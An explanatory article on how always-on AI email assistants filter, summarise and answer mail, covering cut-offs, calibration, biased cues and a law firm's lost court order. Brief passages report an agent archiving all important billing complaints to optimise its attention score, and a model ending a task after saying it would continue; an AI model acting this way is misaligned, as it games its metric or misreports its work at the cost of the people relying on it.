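# Filtering and reply rules in AI assistants that act without review

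## How an assistant handles messages while its user is away

A personal AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that reads one person's messages, sorts them, and answers or acts on some of them. The person it works for is its *user*. The *other party* is whoever the assistant exchanges messages with on the user's behalf, either a person or somebody else's assistant. Early chatbots only responded to questions. The assistants that the big technology companies released in the autumn of 2026 keep working after the user has closed the app, so they may answer and archive a message while the user is asleep.

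Mail filters have long moved messages into folders by sender or keyword, and holiday auto-replies send everyone the same answer. A filter's owner can read the rule it follows, such as "from this address, to that folder". An assistant acts on what a message seems to mean, so it can follow an instruction as loose as "tell me if it matters", but its behavior is harder to predict.

A *standing rule* is an instruction or setting that keeps applying to new messages without anyone looking at it again. For example, a user might tell an assistant in March to archive anything from a shop, and the instruction could still be in force at Christmas. If a shop then sends a recall notice for a child's car seat and the assistant archives it, that is a *miss*, a message that mattered but that the assistant did not *surface*, or show to the user. A *false alarm* is the opposite error, such as interrupting the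 user's dinner with a notification about a sofa sale. *Escalation* means stopping to ask the user before acting, such as checking with them before accepting a Friday meeting.

### What the products do

Meta released its assistant, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. OpenAI followed with dots on 29 September. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe dots as always-on agents that make progress between conversations. Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October (*Release notes*, 2026). Google's assistant, Tasks, was called Gemini Spark until late 2026.

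These assistants are no longer only for enthusiasts. Tasks is free for adults in six countries, including the United States, India and Japan, according to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*. A dot on a personal account at first required a subscription starting at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that the company switched them on by default for its Enterprise customers.

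All four can draft and send mail, but they differ in the checks that apply before a draft is sent. A Muse user chooses whether it may only read mail or also send it, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists sending an email among the sensitive actions that Muse checks with the user first. Google's Tasks can draft replies, send them and sort incoming mail by priority, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* says the company designed it to ask before spending money or sending emails. However, Google's help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action and only some tasks may ask for confirmation.

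OpenAI leaves the user to define what a dot, its always-on agent, "can do on its own". Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes one of the company's launch examples, where a tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

Duet works through the apps that the user has already connected to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Since July, Claude has been able to draft, send and organise mail in Microsoft 365 with an administrator's consent. Since August, it has also been able to answer mail in Gmail, where, 9to5Google noted, a reply can go out "sight-unseen". The user has to ask for the reply and chooses whether to approve it before it is sent. TechRadar nonetheless described a flood of comments from worried users. *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026)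 describes two safeguards in Duet itself, an automatic classifier that checks messages for leaks of sensitive information and a second check with the user before important actions.

Whether an assistant only drafts therefore depends mostly on its settings, and two people with the same product may have assistants that behave rather differently. The other party cannot tell which kind is handling the message. Keverenge reports that OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses so that a user can copy one into a thread.

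### Giving up the inbox

In *Blame My AI Agent* (November 2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler describes letting AI assistants manage his email. For years he had cleared his inbox each day by "snoozing" messages, which hides them until later, and he suspected that he spent more time managing mail than answering it. He then handed that work to Muse, dots and Duet. At first he kept checking the inbox himself, but after a few months he was content to leave it to them.

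Each of the three now gives him a summary every morning. In Muse he has also built a page that lists the messages he needs to answer, with any deadlines and a link for writing each reply. He finds Duet the most useful of the three and is unimpressed by Google's attempt.

He insists on writing his own replies. The assistants draft replies without being asked, and he rejects every draft. He has no complaint about their quality, but he wants to know what the assistants are telling people in his name and what he might be committing to. He also finds reviewing the drafts tedious.

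This is one enthusiast's report, and Siegler is better protected than most users because three assistants read the same mail and one may list what another drops. He says they are very good at picking out what matters, but he doesn't count their mistakes, and he came to trust them while he was still checking his mail himself. Approving drafts, the half of the job he has kept, may not be the riskier half, because he can see and reject a bad draft but nothing appears on the screen when an assistant wrongly hides a message. Siegler partly concedes this in his essay, which opens with an excuse he expects to hear more often, "my AI agent didn't flag this for me", and ends by telling anyone still waiting for an answer to blame the agent.

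### One message, step by step

For example, a user might be on a seven-hour flight when a plumber, whose name she got from a neighbour, writes from an address she has never received a message from. He says he can come on Thursday instead of Friday, but he needs a yes by six o'clock.

The assistant first has to read the message. It may do so on a schedule, as in Google's example of a scan of the week's mail every Monday at nine. It may also start when the message arrives, since OpenAI now lets a change in a connected app start an automation. Or it may come across the message while working in the background. Reynar quotes OpenAI as saying that dots look for ways to help by going through connected apps with tools that can read but not change anything. The user can look up which accounts she has connected, but she does not usually see which messages the assistant opened, or whether it also found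 the neighbour's email from last week with the plumber's name in it.

The assistant next estimates what the message is, such as an appointment, a sales pitch or a fraud, and whether it needs an answer today. It has little evidence, and some of it is misleading, because a sales pitch can come from an unknown sender and set a deadline, just as an urgent request can. Any shortcut that judges a message by such a cue, for example whether the sender is familiar, is a *heuristic*. The estimate determines most of what happens next, but it is the step the user sees least. At best she sees a label or the message's place in a list. Dotson reports that Duet, which is still experimental, may misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent.

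The assistant then does something with the message, or does nothing.

| Treatment of the plumber's message | What the user can see | What usually goes unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces it | The message itself, and an alert when she lands | Why this message earned an alert and others did not |
| Summarises it | A line in the next brief: "plumber offers Thursday" | Whatever the line left out, such as the six o'clock deadline |
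| Archives it | Nothing, unless she goes looking | That there was a decision at all |
| Answers it | A draft awaiting approval, or a reply in the sent folder | How the plumber understood a reply she never read |
| Acts on it | A changed calendar entry | Which reading of the message led to the change |

Muse has an extra checkpoint for actions that leave the user's private workspace. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* explains that a separate agent, the Sentinel, allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. According to SiliconANGLE, the Sentinel looks for a policy that already authorises the action. The user sees only the cases it refers to her. Meta's executives told Axios that they keep these few because people who are asked to approve every small thing start approving by reflex. Lower-risk tasks that the user has authorised before therefore go ahead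 without a new request for approval. A checkpoint on outgoing actions does little for a message that the assistant has filed without telling the user, since filing sends nothing out.

Last, the assistant records what it did. According to Meta, Muse keeps a full log of its past and planned actions that the user can read, which is much more than mail filters have offered. The log is most useful for events, such as a sent email or a booking. A message that the assistant read, took for a pitch and ignored may not count as an event, and even if it does, the user won't read the log unless she suspects something.

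### Where the rules come from

The user wrote some of the rules that decided the plumber's case. In September 2026 Eric Hal Schwartz set ChatGPT to watch his inbox under one such rule, which he describes in TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*. ChatGPT could interrupt him only when a message "created an actual obligation", and it had to have a draft ready. People don't examine a rule like this when they write it because they think they know what it means, but the model makes most of the decision when it interprets "obligation". The plumber's offer creates no obligation until the user accepts it, so on a strict reading the assistant should not interrupt.

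People also tend to write rules against whatever is bothering them at the time. Voorhees (2026), in *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email*, blames this year's "tidal wave of AI-generated pitches" for making his old trouble with email far worse. A rule that someone writes to block those pitches will still be in place when a real tradesman writes. A user may also make a rule without meaning to. Meta advertises that Muse can act on details a person "only mentioned once", so a passing complaint about cold callers might shape what it does months later. The user can tell Muse to forget the complaint if she remembers making it.

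Other rules come with the product. A *default* is a standing rule that applies because nobody changed it. Anthropic designed Duet around work, and Dotson notes that it will therefore treat personal errands as less urgent. A plumber's message could well rank behind a colleague's question about slides, though the user never asked for that order and wrote no instruction she could check. She may not even have been present when someone set the default. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that defaults for an account or a whole workplace can be in place before anybody connects an app.

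Some defaults are cautious. Google leaves Tasks disconnected from a user's apps until the user turns the connections on, and ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it changes anything in Todoist, a to-do list app. Todoist's help page explains how to turn the confirmations off. Cautious defaults interrupt people, so people look for the setting that changes them, but nobody has a reason to look for a default that affects only the order of a list.

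The hardest rules to examine are unwritten habits that the model picked up in training. Siegler may have met one. His Muse page lists the replies he is waiting for before he can get on with other tasks, though he never told it to. He was pleased, but he could not have known whether this was a habit of the model or an instruction that Meta had written into the product, because the two look the same to a user. OpenAI promises more behaviour of this sort, saying that dots "learn what matters to you" and help before the user asks. Users take a useful habit for good service, but a harmful one may show only as a pattern across hundreds of messages, and a suspicious user could not look it up in the settings.

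All these kinds of rules apply to the plumber's message at once. If the user lands and finds that the Thursday slot is gone, the only rule she can see is her own instruction about sales pitches, so she will probably rewrite that. But the problem may have been a default that put work first, or the model's notion of what a pitch looks like, in which case her change won't stop the assistant from mishandling the next plumber's message.

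## How a cut-off decides which messages are never seen

The assistant could not be sure whether the plumber was a tradesman or a salesman, but it still had to decide on a *cut-off*, the estimated probability of importance above which it interrupts someone to show them a message. The cut-off applies to every message, whatever other rules the user has written.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the probability that a message matters, M the cost of a miss, and I the cost of a false alarm, which is usually a few seconds of somebody's attention. Archiving the message has an expected cost of pM, and surfacing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)I. Surfacing is therefore cheaper when

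(1 − p)I < pM, which rearranges to p > I / (I + M).

This is a case of a general principle from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Any program that sorts things into classes should use the probabilities to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless interruption, then M = 50, I = 1, and the cut-off is 1/51, or just under 2%. An assistant with this cut-off will show the user messages that have a 3% chance of mattering, and 97 out of 100 of those will waste her time. She may well conclude that the assistant is bad at its job, although the cut-off follows from how much worse she considers a miss than an interruption.

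Developers often judge a filter by its accuracy, the share of messages it sorts correctly. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each, which sets M equal to I and gives a cut-off of 50%. Many programs start with that cut-off. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to a popular machine-learning library, says that the library's two-way classifiers use 50% by default and calls this "most likely not optimal". If the plumber's message had a 30% chance of mattering, a filter tuned for accuracy would archive it, while a filter with the 2% cut-off would surface it.

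When a language model is told "tell me if it matters", its choices imply a cut-off even if it never calculates a probability. If it archives a group of similar messages and one in ten turns out to matter, that choice implies that a miss is at most nine times as bad as an interruption, whether or not anyone set that figure.

### Thirty-six misses a year

If a user receives 100 messages a day, five of which matter, and the assistant surfaces 98% of the ones that matter, it misses an average of one important message every ten days, or about 36 a year.

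Accuracy is a poor guide here because important messages are so rare. Suppose the assistant also shows her two messages a day that don't matter. It then makes 2.1 errors per 100 messages, so its accuracy is 97.9%. An assistant that archived everything would still be 95% accurate, while missing 1,825 important messages a year. Halving the misses from 36 a year to 18 would raise accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

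The misses are also hard to find. The assistant adds about 93 messages a day to the *discard pile*, all the messages it has archived without showing them to the user. She would have to read about 930 of them to find one that mattered.

### Why one cut-off is not enough

The formula works only if the probabilities are right. An assistant is *calibrated* if, among all the messages it rates at 2%, about 2% really do matter. If 5% of the messages it rates at 1% matter, it is archiving messages the user should see, given how bad she considers each kind of mistake. Calibration is hard to check when the probabilities are this low. Even if a 2% rating is correct, there is a 13% chance that a batch of 100 such messages contains none that matter, so a small test could easily make the assistant look safer than it is.

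*Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) measured calibration on 231 real emails in Italian and English from one person's inbox. When sorting messages by type, a simple statistical classifier trained on a couple of hundred of the owner's labels was right 79% of the time, but its average confidence was only 32%. A small local language model was overconfident, with an average confidence of 70% even on its wrong answers. Using these confidence scores directly in the formula would lead to bad decisions.

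A developer can avoid this problem by ignoring the formula, trying different cut-offs on messages that a person has already labelled, and keeping the one that does the least total harm. As Lucca points out, the program then only has to put messages in the right order. But this method gives a single cut-off for all mail, and the harm from a miss varies widely from one message to the next. The figures below are invented and measure harm in units of one needless interruption.

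| What the message might be | Cost of missing it (M) | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A discount code the user would have used | 1 | 50% |
| A friend's question about the weekend | 10 | 9% |
| The plumber's offer of Thursday | 50 | 2% |
| The recall of a child's car seat | 5,000 | 0.02% |

With a single cut-off of 2%, the assistant would archive a message that had a 1% chance of being a real recall, even though the expected loss equals 50 interruptions. It would also interrupt the user for a discount code she had a 10% chance of wanting. To do better, it needs a separate M for each message. It also needs accurate probabilities, because ranking the messages correctly is no longer enough. scikit-learn's guide handles card fraud this way, with a cost that depends on the size of each transaction. A bank can read the amount off the transaction, but an email seldom states how much the user would lose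 by missing it, so the assistant has to guess M from the same few lines it used to guess p.

Interruptions also vary in how much they disrupt the user, since a notification is worse at dinner than at a desk. *PRISM* (2026), a design for assistants that offer help unasked, therefore adjusts its threshold to the relative harm of false alarms and misses. *Time and Space* (2026), another design for personal assistants, lets a reminder interrupt the user only if a deadline is near, the matter is still open, and the benefit of acting outweighs the harm of interrupting. It leaves others to determine that benefit and harm, which is most of the difficulty.

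*Context Graphs for Proactive Enterprise Agents* (2026) describes a cruder design, a workplace system that applies one minimum score to everything and then shows only a fixed number of the top items. Whether a message passes this second cut-off depends on what else arrived that day, so one that would be shown on a quiet Sunday may be left out on a busy Monday morning. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), which tested models that sort patients' messages to their doctors by urgency, warns of a related problem in which newer messages keep pushing a less urgent one to the bottom. It suggests taking into account how long a message has waited.

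### Gmail's Priority Inbox

Google faced most of these problems in 2010, when it launched an optional feature called Priority Inbox. In *Google Gmail Gets Smarter with Priority Inbox Feature*, Boulton (2010) reported that the aim was to highlight 10 or 20 of the 150 messages that someone might find on arriving at the office. In *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater (2010) describe how their program chose which messages to highlight.

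Google did not want to make users label their mail, so the program learned from how they handled it. The program counted a message as important if the user opened it, replied to it or corrected its label within a set number of days. It could not learn from people who usually took longer than that.

The program used many hundreds of clues to make its prediction. These included the share of the sender's mail the user had read, words in the subject line, whether the user had started the thread, and the labels the user's own filters applied. The program added up the clues, each with its own weight, to get a score s, and converted this to a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−s). Part of each score came from a model of all Gmail users, and part from a small personal model that recorded only how this user differed from the rest.

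Gmail's engineers could not calculate the right cut-off. In spam filtering, people agree fairly well about how bad each kind of error is, but some users wanted far more mail marked as important than others did, and nothing in their behaviour predicted who would want more. The engineers therefore gave each user a personal cut-off and let users do part of the tuning. When someone kept correcting messages in the same direction, Gmail immediately moved that person's cut-off.

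Judged by what users did with their mail, the program was right 80% of the time, give or take five points. Its rate of misses was three to four times its rate of false alarms because of how the engineers had tuned the cut-offs. Aberdeen and colleagues argue that the program did better than these figures suggest, because people open plenty of mail that they admit is unimportant, and each of those messages counted as a miss. That is plausible, but it also means they could not tell how many of the misses were real.

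A second, harsher test used 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand. The general model got 45% of these wrong. Adding the personal models cut the error rate to 38%, and adding the personal cut-offs cut it to 31%. People mostly mark a message when the program has got it wrong, so these rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary mail. The comparison still shows that adding personal cut-offs removed as many errors as adding personal models of what each user reads.

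A miss in Priority Inbox was also fairly harmless, because a message it had underrated still appeared in the inbox under "Everything Else". A high cut-off makes sense when a miss does little harm, but much less sense for an assistant that archives messages below the cut-off or leaves them out of the only summary the user reads.

### What today's inboxes do

Gmail's current version is AI Inbox, which shows a list of suggested to-dos and a summary of topics instead of a list of messages. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, it picks out a user's most important contacts by looking at whom they email often, who is in their address book, and what relationships it can infer from the text. Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that Google extended AI Inbox to paying workplace customers in the United States in October 2026.

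According to Google's help page, *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, AI Inbox draws only on the Primary tab, so a message that Gmail has already sorted into Promotions or Social cannot become a to-do. It also does not support attachments or encrypted mail, so it may overlook a due date that appears only in an attached bill. A message therefore has to pass two filters in turn. If each let through 98% of the messages that matter, and their errors were unrelated, the user in the example would miss about 72 of those messages a year instead of 36. Google gives no error rate for either filter on that page or in its announcement.

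Aberdeen and colleagues noticed that Priority Inbox users were more confident about archiving mail in bulk. Google has since made this easier. Touil (2026) reports in *Gmail AI Inbox Bundles Newsletters for One-Click Archiving* that AI Inbox now groups newsletters and promotions into bundles that workplace users can archive with one click. If the recall notice for the car seat is in the bundle, that click archives it too.

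*Argo* (Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, built with an unnamed leading email provider. The system scores each message's priority from one to five and decides whether the message is urgent and whether it needs a reply, an action or a meeting. The researchers estimate that using the language model GPT-4.1 for all of this would cost such a provider $5–10 billion a month, so Argo uses much cheaper models. For the priority score, a small model answers first, and Argo passes the message to a larger one only if the small model's confidence is below a threshold.

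These thresholds balance the provider's computing costs against quality, which is measured as agreement with GPT-4.1. No user said which messages mattered, so if GPT-4.1 would have missed the plumber's message, Argo is scored as correct for missing it too. Argo also lets an organisation use a cheaper model at busy times for groups of staff whose mail it considers less sensitive to errors, and Ray and colleagues expect that customers may choose these groups by job title. Argo could then miss more of a junior employee's messages than the boss's, and the employee would have no way of knowing.

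Users still disagree. Blake Barnes, who leads the Gmail product, told Fortune (2026) that everyone has a different idea of the ideal email assistant.

### Tests of language models on real mail

Lucca's study is the most direct recent test of how often such systems ignore mail that matters. An assistant in the inbox already labelled each message by type, partly with keyword rules. Lucca found that its stored labels were right 28% of the time, whereas labelling every message an "update" would have been right 57% of the time. The sample was not random, but Lucca concludes that the labels had never carried any information, and that this went unnoticed because nobody had counted how many were correct.

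Of the 231 emails, 68 needed a reply or a task. The simple classifier was the most accurate system at recognising noise, getting 90% of messages right, but it ignored 12 of those 68. Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized language model from Google, got 81% right and ignored three.

| System | Important emails ignored (of 68) | Noise left in the inbox | Needless tasks created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 12 | 4 | 2 |
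| Simple classifier, cut-off chosen by cost | 7 | 33 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3 | 40 | 19 |

For the second row, Lucca counted a miss as ten times as bad as a needless task or a piece of noise, and chose the cut-off that gave the lowest weighted error total. Misses fell from 12 to seven, and the noise left in the inbox rose from four messages to 33. The model and its training were the same, so the cut-off caused the whole difference. With this weighting, the leading systems' error totals did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so the study does not show which one to use.

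The best result in the table is worse than the 98% in the running example. It missed three of 68 emails, or about 4%. At that rate, a user who gets five important messages a day would miss about 80 a year. With so few emails, the true miss rate could be from about 1% to 12%. Lucca did not test the largest commercial models, which may well do better.

It is also unclear what a perfect score would mean. Two people who had not seen the owner's labels read 60 of the emails, and each thought five needed a reply, while the owner had marked 18. Their judgements about replies agreed with the owner's hardly more than chance would produce, although they easily agreed on each message's type. Whether a message deserves an answer seems to depend heavily on who receives it, and a new assistant knows little about that person.

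Instructions can also move the cut-off. In one test in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an AI agent sorted mail for a fictional product manager who wanted to see anything urgent or from customers. The instructions added that the agent's performance score was the share of the manager's attention that went to core work, and that messages about billing complaints would count against it. This score penalized interruptions heavily but did not penalize missed messages. Four of the most important messages in the inbox concerned billing complaints, and the agent archived all four.

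An assistant may also stop halfway. *EmailBench* (2026), a set of workplace email tasks, includes a run in which an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to sort an inbox by several criteria in order. It ended the run after writing that it would continue fetching messages, and never delivered the final report. Its overall score was high enough to pass, and it failed only because the graders also required it to finish the job.

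### The order that the lawyers did not see

In March 2014 a Florida court ordered the Emerald Coast Utilities Authority to pay the other side's legal fees in a case about the compulsory purchase of land. The court's clerk emailed the order to the authority's law firm, Odom & Barlow, at 7:28 one evening. The firm said it learned of the order only after the appeal deadline had passed, and it asked the court to reissue the order so that it could appeal.

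The Florida District Court of Appeal's *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017) describes a law firm whose server had, since 2011, permanently deleted whatever its built-in filter classified as spam, without telling the recipient. The firm's IT consultant had warned that the filter was very unreliable and might catch legitimate messages. Richard Barlow, one of the firm's lawyers, turned down an outside filtering service because he did not want to spend the money.

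Nobody proved that the filter deleted this order. The clerk's records indicated that the firm's server had accepted the email, but the firm had no backups and had set the server to keep no logs, which saved disk space. The consultant said only that deletion was possible. ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure* went further in its report on the court's first opinion, that August, and reported that the system "apparently" took the order for spam and erased it. The court replaced that opinion in October, but the firm lost both times. The court said the firm had made "a conscious decision to use a defective email system without any safeguards".

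A spam filter's cut-off may suit ordinary mail, where losing a message usually does little harm. The firm applied the same cut-off to court orders, where a missed message could lose its client an appeal. The firm also raised M for all its mail by deleting the messages the filter caught, because nobody could recover them. The opposing lawyers received the order by email, but they did not depend on it because a paralegal also checked the court's website every three weeks. Odom & Barlow learned of the order only after the fees went unpaid and that paralegal contacted them.

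Siegler likens blaming an AI agent for a missed email to the "dog ate my homework" excuse. The Florida judges quoted a federal court in Alabama that made the same comparison in 2011 about a lawyer who blamed his email for a missed motion.

### The case for filtering hard

Filters exist because attention is scarce, and the formula supports them more strongly than the Florida case might suggest. Without an assistant, the user in the running example would be interrupted by 95 unimportant messages a day. With it, she has two false alarms a day and misses an important message about once every ten days. If a miss is as bad as 50 interruptions, these errors are together equivalent to seven interruptions a day. She would be better off reading everything only if the average miss were worse than 930 interruptions.

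At ten seconds for each unimportant message, 930 interruptions take about two and a half hours, and most missed emails probably do less harm than losing that much time. Over a year the assistant would save her around 94 hours. Real savings have been smaller. Aberdeen et al. found that Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) gave a figure of 15% for Gmail users in general, but that compares people who chose the feature with people who didn't, and their habits may already have differed.

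The comparison also overestimates the user, because it assumes that she would notice every important message if she sorted her own mail. People miss some of them. A reviewer for Android Authority admits to missing important emails among the promotions and scams, and found AI Inbox useful mainly for what it removed. If the user overlooked 3% of the messages that mattered while skimming 100 a day, she would miss about 55 a year, more than the assistant does. Neither Google's engineers nor Lucca measured how often people miss messages this way, so the real figure could be higher or lower. A very low cut-off can bring the same problem back, because an assistant that surfaces 60 messages a day leaves the user skimming again.

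The argument is strong for newsletters and receipts, which make up much of the pile and do little harm if lost. It is weaker for the few messages, such as a court order or a hospital appointment, where missing even one could outweigh the 94 hours saved. The assistant could filter the first kind strictly and let through almost anything that might be the second, but it would then have to recognise a court's email, and many fraudsters make their emails look like a court's.

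## Which cues the assistant relies on and whom they misjudge

An assistant that estimates importance from cues such as a familiar sender or a stated deadline can judge most messages correctly and still hide every important message that one group of people sends.

Suppose that 40 of the user's 100 daily messages come from people she knows, and that four of the five messages that matter are among them. A message from someone she knows then has a 10% chance of mattering, six times the 1.7% chance (one in 60) for a message from a stranger, so whether she knows the sender is an informative cue. But if the assistant used no other cue, its 2% cut-off would make it archive all 60 strangers' messages, including one a day that mattered. It would never archive a message from her friends or colleagues, so every wrongly archived message would come from a stranger, such as the plumber.

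A cue fails when an important message happens to lack it, or when an unimportant message happens to have it.

| Cue | Important message it can bury | Unimportant message it can promote |
|---|---|---|
| Known sender | A hospital calling from a new number | A joke that a colleague forwards to everyone |
| Urgent wording | A clinic's "please ring when convenient" about an abnormal scan | The "last chance" to buy a sofa |
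| Fluent style | A neighbour's awkward note, in her second language, about a leak | A polished pitch from a language model |
| Early arrival | A better quote from a builder who replies the next morning | A quote from a firm with an automatic responder |
| Not looking like bulk mail | The recall of a child's car seat | A mass promotion customised for each recipient |

### Known and unknown senders

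Millions of people already have a filter of this kind on their phones. Since 2019 iPhone owners have been able to send calls from unknown numbers straight to voicemail. Apple's September 2025 software added a milder option, in which the phone asks unknown callers for a name and a reason, then shows the answer to the owner, who decides whether to pick up. Owners can also have texts from unknown numbers go to a separate folder without an alert.

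Hospitals often call from a switchboard or from a clinic the patient has never dealt with, so the phone treats them like telemarketers. Asking callers for a reason helps, because a nurse can say that the call is about test results, but an automated appointment line may not be able to answer. A text about a cancelled operation will wait in the folder until the owner looks there, though she at least knows that the folder exists and that everything in it comes from strangers. Kagi, which sells an email service, similarly plans to hold mail from new senders until the user approves them. That would work for the plumber if the user checked the list before six o'clock and recognised his name.

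The case for screening strangers is getting stronger because more of their mail now comes from machines. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) reports a sharp increase in promotional emails that appear to come from someone asking an AI to find hundreds of people and write to each of them individually. Some AI agents also send email on their own behalf. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a message from an agent that had been given $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. If such mail doubled strangers' messages from 60 to 120 a day, the chance that any one message mattered would fall to 0.8%. The assistant would then rate the plumber's message as less important, even though the message was the same.

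Language models may also favour familiar names without being told to. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels with varying prices and ratings. Five ignored the details and nearly always chose the first hotel. Of the other 23, 11 preferred each of the five big chains to an independent hotel of the same price and quality. That number fell to seven after Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood. A hotel chain is only loosely comparable to an email sender, but an assistant with the same habit might give an email from a large company more weight than one from a self-employed plumber.

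### Urgent wording

The plumber's six o'clock deadline was real, but a sofa shop can invent one. None of the studies here tested how invented deadlines affect an email assistant. The closest evidence comes from shopping experiments in which sellers claim that stock is running out.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two equivalent products and added one sentence to the description of one. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time, and used the increase to measure the sentence's value in money. For six of the cues tested, models chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the cues' values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price. "Only a few left in stock" won more often at equal prices than a sentence about how many buyers keep the product, but it was worth less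 money. An urgent phrase may therefore have the most influence when a model has little other information, as is often the case with a short message from a stranger.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result. The researchers built a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and badges. A badge saying that only a few items remained had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to buy. The experiments used different wording, layouts and models, so they don't establish how models in general respond to urgency. If a user changes assistants, the new one could react to deadlines quite differently.

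When an assistant treats urgent wording as a sign of importance, people who understate things are at a disadvantage. A clinic, for example, may write mildly so as not to frighten a patient. The assistant could still tell that the message matters from the word "scan" and the sender's address, but it would have to give those more weight than the tone.

### Fluent style

Good writing used to take effort, so it was some evidence that the sender cared about the message. With language models it takes almost no effort, and the models also seem to rate prose like their own more highly.

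In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same five models then chose between the human and AI versions of each item, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives the results for texts GPT-4 wrote.

| What the text described | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
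|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures matter because the AI versions might simply have been better. People also preferred GPT-4's text for papers and films, so quality could explain part of the models' preference. Quality is a weaker explanation for products, where most people preferred the human version. However, only 13 people took part, six for each type of text, and they were research assistants rather than real shoppers.

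The models might have been recognising and favouring their own writing. Żatuchin (2026) checked this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* by reanalysing 21,828 of the choices. After adjusting for how often the models chose each writer overall and for each judge's general preference for AI text, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text about two percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The general preference for AI text remained, and every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. A sender therefore doesn't need to know which assistant will read a message, because other models are likely to favour text from one popular model too.

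Żatuchin reanalyzed the original data, which came from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are now several generations old, and the results do not show whether current models have the same preference.

If they do, people who write without a model's help would be at a disadvantage, especially when writing in a second language. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people would have to pay for an AI system to write for them so that other AI systems treat them fairly. The experiment didn't involve email or test non-native writers, so this is an extrapolation. An email assistant also isn't choosing between two descriptions of the same thing, though a neighbour's clumsy note about a leak does compete with dozens of well-written pitches for the user's attention.

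An assistant could also misjudge people who get a model's help with their writing. A user tired of AI-generated pitches might tell her assistant to archive anything that reads as if an AI wrote it. The assistant would then archive a message from a neighbour who had asked a chatbot to correct her English.

### The first offer and the top of the list

An assistant looking for something on the user's behalf, such as a builder, also has to decide how long to wait for replies. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, examined this in a simulated market where assistants ordered meals or hired contractors for customers. The assistants searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' own agents, and could then pay for one of the offers those agents sent back.

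Every model Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. The lowest rate was 60%, for GPT-4.1 in its least biased condition, where it chose the third offer 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that a business in such a market could gain more by replying faster than by improving its service.

Taking the first offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, and a person with a burst pipe would sensibly hire the first competent plumber to answer. The customer loses out when a better offer arrives later, and another of the experiments suggests that this happens. When the researchers showed the assistants 100 search results instead of three, customers ended up worse off, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that accepting early offers contributed,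 because an assistant that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first. Longer lists may also have confused the models, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

An option's position in a list can also affect the assistant's choice. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, all three main models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so an assistant's choices could change after an update even if the user changes no settings.

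Newer evidence suggests that this bias is weaker when a capable model can see all the options at once. The five models that always took Kireyev's first hotel were all small models whose weights anyone can download. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answers to law school admission questions had no systematic effect on any of the eight models tested, though those questions have a right answer and most choices between messages don't. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports little position bias in most of the models tested and more in people, so a user who picked a builder from the list herself might do no better than the assistant.

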